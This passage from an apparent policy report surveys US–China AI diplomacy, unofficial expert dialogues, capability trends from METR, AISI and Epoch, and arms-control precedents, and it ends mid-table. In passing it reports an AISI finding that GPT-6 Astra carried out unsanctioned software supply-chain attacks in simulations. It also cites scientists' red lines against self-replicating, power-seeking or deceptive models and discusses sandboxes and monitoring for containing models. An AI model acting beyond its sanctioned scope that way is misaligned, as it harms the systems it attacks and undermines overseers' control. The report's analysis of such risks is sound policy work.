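Every body in the table fails the fifth test, so none counts as an arrangement between the two powers. The Bletchley summit passed the other four when it took place, because both governments signed a text on advanced AI and arranged further meetings. The New Delhi summit passes on participation, text and follow-up, with another summit due in Switzerland in 2027, but it hardly addresses frontier risks. The Security Council's September meeting addressed those risks with both powers present, but it produced no agreed text.

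The Global Dialogue has a founding resolution and a date for its next session, and it is open to all governments. Whether both powers take part depends on what the United States does in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York. If an American delegation attended only to repeat its objection, the United States would formally be taking part, but the Dialogue would still lack the cooperation of the country where most frontier developers are based.

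## What do unofficial dialogues and researchers add?

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for more than four years when their governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Such meetings were still frequent in 2026. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and found them "very substantive", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). She said people talk more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. That privacy also means outsiders can judge only the few dialogues that publish something.

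### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started them, and the first round took place that October. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, later led the American team. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, he counted eleven rounds by January 2025.

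*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes the unofficial talks from the Chinese organizers' side. The teams met twice a year even when relations were at their worst, and they kept their governments informed by inviting official observers and sending summary reports.

In the early rounds each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thinks the memos had the most effect, because a country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers is tempted to cut corners itself. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell which country's system had gone wrong. Later she put Americans and Chinese on the same team, so they had to deal with an accident together instead of defending their own side.

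The main text from the talks is a glossary, published in August 2024. Xiao and Zhu report consensus on 25 terms but a lasting disagreement about how autonomy differs from intelligence. Brookings explains that for the first six terms, the teams compared their governments' published definitions and did not try to write a common one. Negotiators can use such a glossary to see where the two armed forces mean different things by the same word. Members of both delegations also published a joint paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson and colleagues).

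Some disagreements were about the technology itself. In January 2025 one Chinese participant, Lu Chuanying, doubted that current methods would lead to AI that matches human thinking in general, while Xiao said Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on this. A government that shares Lu's doubts has less reason to negotiate about the risk of losing control of AI. By July 2026 the mood had apparently changed. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that he was now hearing from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up.

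### Scientists and party officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West to discuss extreme risks. They met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, and issued a statement each time, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took part in Shanghai.

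In the statements, the scientists ask for much more than the two governments have agreed on in any text. In the first, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records. In Beijing they proposed red lines, summarized in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*: nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they wanted developers to prove to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross those lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency preparedness and research into independent verification.

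The statements show that prominent Chinese scientists will publicly endorse specific limits, including ones that would restrict Chinese companies. But the signatories may not represent most AI researchers in either country, because scientists who travel to a meeting on extreme risks are likely to take those risks seriously already.

The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research rather than rules for governments. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version, which came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in July. It covers, among other subjects, how to test AI systems, assess the risk of losing control of them and build secure facilities for evaluation. Rivals can agree on research topics more easily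 than on prohibitions. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, complains that the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report have developed largely in isolation.

Politicians and business leaders have a separate channel. The New York-based Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's international department held their third Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026. About 40 people attended, and AI was one of several subjects, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). The article lists officials from Chinese government departments but describes the Americans as coming from strategic and business circles, so such a meeting can carry messages more directly to Beijing than to Washington.

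### Did unofficial talks lead to the Lima statement?

Participants often point to the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, credits the glossary. Kahl was more careful, saying that the two teams found they agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it.

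The dates fit Kahl's version. In April 2024 Brookings reported that both teams thought humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents said nearly the same thing seven months later. The idea could have reached both governments through the official observers and the summary reports.

Unofficial talks have also helped official ones on a related subject. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that the Americans used unofficial meetings to float ideas about how to resume contact, at what level and on which topics, and then negotiated through formal channels. Her account is stronger evidence than Shanahan's because she was in government and used the results herself, but it concerns military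 contacts in general, not nuclear weapons.

There are good reasons to doubt that the talks were decisive. The United States had committed to human control in 2022, when Kahl was at the Pentagon, so he may have brought an American position to the talks instead of taking a new idea home. American officials also asked China directly for the same commitment, and the official negotiation took more than a year. Forrest's claim about the glossary is the least convincing, because the teams had already agreed on the nuclear principle by April 2024, four months before they published the glossary.

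Washington did not need persuading, so the talks could have made a difference mainly in Beijing. Chinese specialists could have examined the idea without time pressure and told their government that the Americans were serious about it. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed that this happened. Xiao, who attended the first round, says only that the talks built understanding and trust among the experts, and she acknowledges that tension between the countries limited progress. Her centre's reports to the Chinese government might settle the question, but they have not been published.

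The Geneva meeting is also a reason for caution about how much unofficial talks help. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the unofficial dialogue for seven years, calls the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. By then the experts had more than four years of practice in setting a common agenda, but this evidently did not help the governments much. Unofficial talks probably made the Lima statement easier to reach, but nobody has shown that it would have failed without them.

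### How much research is there?

No one appears to have counted or mapped the research on AI governance between the great powers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing work limited. It cites five earlier studies, from 2022 to 2024, that compare the two countries' AI policies or classify their documents. Other researchers have written about Cold War precedents, extreme risks, and topics that unofficial talks can cover without leaking secrets. The field is small and mostly recent, and some of its researchers also help run the dialogues. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author on the two studies described below, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the IDAIS meetings.

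#### What could the two countries talk about?

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in what each country tells its own public and companies. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. The team read them in the original languages, tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method they covered, and rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

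Only two risks showed strong overlap: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. On methods, both countries' documents strongly supported using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and what companies should disclose.

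A moderate rating can hide a large difference. Documents from both countries mention dangerous chemicals, for example, but a Chinese state-linked test treated them as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to discuss the subject could pass the Chinese test and still fail the American one if a determined user could get around the refusal.

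Some of the study's evidence is out of date. Its documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The study also did not measure how consistently different researchers tagged the same passage. It recommended official talks on testing for national-security risks and on keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors. Bessent named non-state actors as a risk in September 2026, so the recommendation to discuss them is still relevant even though much of the American policy behind it is no longer in force.

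#### What could they safely do together?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered joint technical work, which is riskier than talking. They asked of each kind of work whether it might:

- make AI more powerful in general;
- help the rival more than oneself;
- expose other secrets that matter to national security;
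- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these questions to four areas and judged researching verification and writing shared protocols to be easier than sharing infrastructure or jointly evaluating models. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would reveal little about anyone's models. Shared computing facilities are harder because a partner could use them for other purposes.

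Evaluation is difficult for the less obvious reason that testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it is, and the techniques they use can make it better at everything. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and developers have built it into some products. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks may also reveal what a government knows about its own weak points. Rivals could avoid most of these problems by testing for bias or false statements instead, though those are not the dangers that worry them most.

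The ratings rest on argument and historical examples, not on an experiment or a survey. The paper does not estimate the benefits of each kind of work, and a safe project may still not be worth doing. It also concedes that countries use standards to promote their own interests.

American and Chinese scientists cooperate more than the diplomatic record suggests. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American researchers working on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position since, although their data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. Most American papers on the subject had no foreign co-author.

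### Objections to unofficial talks

The most obvious objection to unofficial dialogues is that their participants cannot commit anyone to anything. Edelman accepts this but considers it an advantage, because governments can deny any connection with an idea that fails. He adds that officials lack the time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, and depend on outsiders for them.

Chinese participants are also less independent than American ones. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying in October 2026 that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal on the Chinese side. He was talking about official dialogue, but a professor at a state university probably won't depart far from the government's position without permission either. This makes the talks less free but more informative, because if Chinese scholars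 publish a joint text with Americans, Beijing probably has no strong objection to it.

The meetings are also fragile. Xiao said each new round of sanctions made them harder to hold. In 2020 Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military programmes from entering the United States. Meeting in third countries avoids such restrictions. Kahl said the Brookings–Tsinghua talks would not be possible without Minderoo's money. A government could fund the talks instead, but they would then look less independent.

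Critics also fear that safety talks will give know-how to a rival. The fear is partly justified, because some safety methods also improve performance. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it better behaved and more useful. The best response is to choose the subject of the talks carefully. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. It gained from fewer Soviet accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

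Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants American and Chinese experts to exchange methods for testing whether people could lose control of a model, and for building sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain it. These subjects belong to evaluation and infrastructure, the two areas Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. But they make an exception for work on systems that monitor and control AI, which they think carries less risk than testing the models directly. A better sandbox would mainly help a rival have fewer accidents, as long as neither side described the weak points of the sandboxes it was using.

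Research on AI governance between the great powers is thin, but it contains usable proposals. The unofficial dialogues have produced joint texts on advanced AI and kept meeting for years, which the governments' own AI dialogue has yet to do. But they fail the first of the five tests, because neither government is a party to them and no government is known to have adopted the scientists' red lines.

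## How large is the gap between AI's capabilities and diplomatic attention?

No single figure can express this gap, because AI capabilities and diplomatic attention have no common unit. Researchers measure capabilities by task lengths and test scores, while the evidence of diplomatic attention is in meetings, texts, staff and money. But changes in each can be tracked over the same period. The obvious period runs from the first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, to the second, in September 2026.

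### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI capabilities comes from METR, the American research group that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

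A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is in that range, always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The experts who were timed also started without background knowledge of the task, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project.

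The readings have become less certain as the models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had worried both governments that spring, and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

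On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

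AI seems to be improving fastest at work whose success a computer can check automatically. Much of what diplomats and generals do can't be checked this way, but a lot of hacking can, because the intruder either gets into the system or doesn't.

### Attacks on computer networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar measurement for cyberattacks, testing whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI requires an 80 per cent success rate, which makes its horizons shorter than METR's. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes.

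In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

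AISI has the same difficulty as METR with its longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Its two "cyber ranges" are harder tests, in which a model attacks a simulated company network from start to finish. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one, which takes 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. But the networks are small, nobody defends them, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. The results are better evidence of the danger to a badly protected business than to a defence ministry.

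### One score for everything

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 by definition. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before the Geneva talks, scores 128.8. By the end of August 2026, the highest score in Epoch's table was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The frontier rose by nearly 34 points between the two official sessions, more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

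Models set a new record on the index 14 times in that period. Some of those gains may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap, but the overall rise is much larger than the uncertainty. Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step before they answer.

Epoch's index has risen in a straight line while METR's horizons have grown exponentially. Both can be right, because whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does, so nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on an index is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160.

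### Are the tests too generous?

Several critics think these measures make AI look more capable than it is. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human testers are few and unrepresentative. Most of the tasks don't penalize mistakes, for example, whereas an intruder on a well-defended network may lose access after one. METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real work.

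Evidence from inside companies supports this. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models, including the top two on its own index, on its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

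In one respect, though, the published figures understate companies' capabilities. Earlier in November METR published a study of Anthropic based on eleven weeks inside the company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

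Critics make a strong case that a horizon should not be read as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. Their case is weaker against the claim that AI has improved a great deal since 2024, because three organizations using different methods all find a large improvement. How much AI has improved at real work is much less certain.

### What diplomacy has to show

The two official US-China sessions on AI were 859 days apart. At the first, in Geneva, the American side affirmed the need to keep lines of communication on AI risk open, according to the White House. The second took place on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade talks. The Chinese commerce ministry's account of that round, in Global Times, contained one sentence on the AI dialogue.

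| Measure | From the Geneva talks to the New York talks |
|---|---|
| Official sessions on AI between the two | None |
| Presidential meetings known to have dealt with AI | Lima, November 2024, and Beijing, May 2026 |
| Jointly signed texts on AI | None |
| Matching statements | One, on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Full-time staff for the AI dialogue | No published figure |
| Budget for the AI dialogue | No published figure |

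Counting meetings is a crude way to measure attention. It leaves out unofficial dialogues, preparatory work by officials at home and messages sent through embassies. It also gives a summit that spent five minutes on AI the same weight as one that spent an hour. Staff numbers would be a better guide, since a government that assigns fifty people to a problem is taking it seriously, but neither government is known to publish them.

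### Seven doublings or four

The two sessions were about 28 months apart. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow 128-fold in that time (seven doublings). At the average rate from 2019 to early 2025, one doubling every seven months, they would grow only 16-fold (four doublings).

The table applies this to a horizon of ten minutes in May 2024, a round figure close to METR's original estimate for GPT-4o.

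| Doubling time | Doublings in 28 months | Growth | Ten minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 | 16-fold | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 7 months until September 2024, then 4 | 6.6 | about 95-fold | about 16 hours |
| 4.2 months | 6.7 | about 102-fold | about 17 hours |
| 4 months | 7 | 128-fold | 21 hours 20 minutes |

The slow rate doesn't fit the recent readings, since it would have brought the horizon to only 80 minutes by February 2026, and the low end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is five hours. The four-month rate describes only the period since September 2024, and the Geneva talks took place four months before that. The mixed calculation in the second row is therefore the most defensible, at about 95-fold.

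Even that is less exact than it looks. In its own analysis of METR's data, AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. Over 28 months, the longer doubling time gives about 102-fold growth instead of 128-fold. The higher results in the table are also at or above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR no longer considers its measurements reliable.

### Task length and danger

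Most long tasks are harmless, so a model that completes tasks a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more dangerous. OpenAI's November announcement of a new frontier model, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises better slides, spreadsheets and legal documents. Such improvements give the United States and China nothing to negotiate about.

But short tasks can be dangerous too. An American military system reportedly mistook a merchant ship for a smuggler of nuclear material, and a computer can make that kind of mistake in seconds. Better AI might even reduce this danger by making fewer such mistakes.

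The harm also depends on what a model does without being asked, and two models with the same time horizon could differ greatly in this. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Other factors are who can use a model, what safeguards it has and how well its potential victims protect themselves.

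The need for diplomacy depends on whether one government's AI can harm the other and whether either could prevent that alone, so it doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to AI's capabilities. Governments need a contact point if an AI system can break into foreign hospitals, but they don't need a second one if the system gets twice as good at it. The 1963 hotline needed better equipment over the years, but it didn't have to grow with the arsenals. Holding 128 times as many meetings after Geneva wouldn't have closed the gap, and a single meeting that settled what counts as a serious incident might have done more good.

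More modestly, the calculation shows how quickly a negotiator's knowledge goes out of date. An official who had learned in Geneva what AI could do would have had to learn most of it again when they returned to the subject in New York.

### Money and staff

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan a combined $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to totals Tom's Hardware compiled after their first-quarter results (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The public bodies that test or study AI have tiny budgets by comparison, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons.

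| Body | Year | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | 2026, planned | About $725 billion in capital spending |
| IAEA | 2025 | Regular budget of somewhat more than €400 million, about 2,500 staff |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mid-2020s | About £66 million a year |
| American AI institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2026 | 40 experts, no known separate budget for the secretariat |
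| METR | 2026 | About 30 people, mainly philanthropic funding |

The four companies plan to spend about 1,500 times the IAEA's budget and about 8,000 times what Britain spends on its institute. METR, whose chart both investors and officials follow, gets free computing credits but no money from the companies whose models it tests, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The table omits China's spending on similar work because China publishes no comparable figure.

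These ratios are easy to misuse. Capital spending pays for data centres and chips that last several years and also run online shops, office software and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build two of the most capable model families, are not among the four companies, although they rent computing power from some of them. The companies also fund safety research, which the table doesn't count. Governance mostly consists of people talking, writing and checking, which costs very little compared with a data centre.

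The IAEA's budget is small compared with the industry it inspects. The world's nuclear reactors produce about 2,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth roughly $130 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour. The agency's regular budget is about a third of one per cent of that, and it pays for much besides inspections. The same share of the four companies' capital spending would be about $2.5 billion a year. The comparison is loose because it sets capital spending against sales, but it suggests that a ratio of hundreds to one is normal even where inspectors do their job, and that a ratio of thousands to one is harder to dismiss.

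Comparing the institutes' resources with their workload is more informative than comparing them with Amazon's spending on buildings. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model properly, and it warns that its list does not include every notable release. In May 2026 its page had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A few million dollars more would make a difference to this work.

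### Is the delay unusual?

States have usually taken a long time to reach agreements about new weapons, and longer to agree on limits they could verify. The table compares three earlier cases with AI.

| Technology | First use | First proposal | First agreement | First verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968, for states without the bomb; SALT, 1972, for the superpowers |
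| Biological weapons | First World War, against livestock | 1925 | Ban on use, 1925; ban on possession, 1972 | None |
| Cyber operations | Disputed, at the latest Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 | Russian resolution at the UN, 1998 | US–Russian crisis contacts, 2013; UN norms and Obama–Xi accord, 2015 | None |
| Frontier AI | GPT-4, 2023, as a rough starting point | OpenAI's call for an agency like the IAEA, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None |

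#### Nuclear weapons

The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in June 1946, ten months after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have run every dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed in the Security Council.

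The two powers took seventeen years to agree on anything substantial. In 1963, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, so the ban was partly verifiable without inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required IAEA inspections, but only for countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. The superpowers accepted limits on their own arsenals in the SALT agreements of 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima and 23 years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet test is the fairer starting point, since there was only one nuclear power before it. The agreements froze the number of missile launchers for five years and restricted missile defences. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and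 promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Nuclear weapons advanced far faster than diplomacy. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, had the force of about 50 million, a more than 3,000-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings, in sixteen years. The American arsenal grew from a handful of bombs to about 28,000 warheads in 1963. Later, both sides built smaller warheads that were more accurate and more useful in war, so explosive force stopped being a good guide to the danger. Time horizons could similarly stop being a good guide to the danger of AI.

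#### Biological weapons

A ban can have little effect if nobody checks compliance, as the history of biological weapons shows. During the First World War, German agents infected horses and other animals that the Allies needed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons, but states could still make them, and Japan used plague against Chinese towns in the 1940s. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned possession as well.

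The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside a civilian pharmaceutical organization and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American companies' secrets.

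Counting treaties in 1975 would have given a badly mistaken measure of the gap. The biological agreement looks like a success if judged only by its date, because its ban on possession came in the same year as SALT.

#### Cyber operations

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour online. One is that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cybertheft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

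The accord seemed to work at first. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the presidents met. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. China denied it, and the accord had no procedure for settling the dispute. Neither government had ruled out ordinary espionage, so an intruder caught stealing a company's blueprints could claim to have been looking for military secrets.

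#### How AI compares

Governments have been quick to make statements about AI. The Bletchley Declaration came less than eight months after GPT-4, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed a year later. GPT-4's release is a disputable starting point, because armies were already using AI to sort surveillance images before 2020, and researchers had been warning about advanced AI for even longer. But even counting from an earlier date, the diplomatic response to AI was not much slower than the response to nuclear weapons.

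It isn't unusual for diplomacy to trail technology, and the 28 months without talks are short compared with the 17 years after the Baruch Plan. AI stands out for how much changed in those months. The precedents also give little reason to think that a verified limit will follow the first statements. Verified limits did follow for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, large factories and missiles that satellites can see, but they have not for biological or cyber weapons.

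### Where AI differs

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so they knew how many they had and did not have to ask a company what the weapons could do. A government may know less about a frontier AI system than the engineers at the private company that built it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

AI also improves fast enough to make an agreement outdated while officials are still drafting it. Suppose the two governments had agreed in early 2026 to notify each other of any model that completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. No model could do it then, so the threshold would have seemed comfortably high, but one did within months. By contrast, the SALT negotiators could freeze launchers for five years because both sides knew roughly what a launcher would look like when the freeze ended.

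AI's range of uses also makes it harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. A state can give up a nuclear warhead without losing hospital software or tax revenue, because warheads have no civilian customers. But the same AI model can write a contract, look for a new drug and break into a server. Biology has this problem too, but a government can ban work on particular germs. With AI, it would have to restrict some uses of a product while millions of people keep using it for everything else.

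AI is easy to copy. A trained model is a file, and a company that publishes the weights can't take them back. According to AISI, the Chinese GLM-5.2, the best openly available model for cyberattacks in mid-2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months that AISI had measured earlier. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached a level on Epoch's index that American models had passed in February or March. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, so copying doesn't give everyone the same power. But if Washington and Beijing agreed on strict safeguards for their most capable models, they might have only about half a year before anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills.

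## Why do rivals find it hard to limit AI together?

Two governments can both prefer slower and safer AI development and still fail to agree on it, because neither can trust the other to hold back. Political scientists worked out why long before AI, mostly by studying fleets and missiles. Their theories explain much, but not all, of what the United States and China have done about AI chips since 2022.

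### The security dilemma

There is no world government to force states to keep their promises, so each state looks after its own safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same ships could have raided German trade and cut off German colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack.

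After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. But a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software, and Chinese military planners have to allow for that. If they respond by building a similar model, they will confirm the fears in Washington.

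According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fort, for example, is clearly defensive because it can't be used to invade. AI fails the second condition because the same model can be used for both attack and defence. It is still unclear whether AI favours defenders. They can search their own code for flaws before anyone else does, but an attacker needs only one that they missed.

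Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to a policy. For example, the United States loosened its rules on selling AI chips to China in January 2026 and tightened them again in November, under the same president.

### Relative gains

A state may also refuse a deal that would benefit it, because its rival would gain more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. In a footnote, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* acknowledges that a state can welcome benefits to the other side only if they don't make the other side better able to threaten it later.

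The American rule of January 2026 on the H200, an advanced but no longer leading chip made by the American company Nvidia, turns this concern into a numerical limit. Both sides gain from each sale, since Nvidia makes a profit and the Chinese buyer gets computing power. Yet the rule allows a company to ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). One stated purpose of the conditions is to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

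The concern that a rival will gain more also complicates cooperation on safety. If American and Chinese laboratories shared a technique that prevented accidents and also made training cheaper, both would benefit, but the side with fewer chips would gain more from the savings.

### A game with invented numbers

A simple game shows when such fears prevent restraint. Two powers each decide whether to race or hold back. Without accidents, each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

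Racing can also cause an accident, in which case each side loses 50 points, whoever caused it. The probability of an accident is q if one side races and 1.5q if both do. The table gives one side's expected score for three values of q.

| Choices | Formula | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
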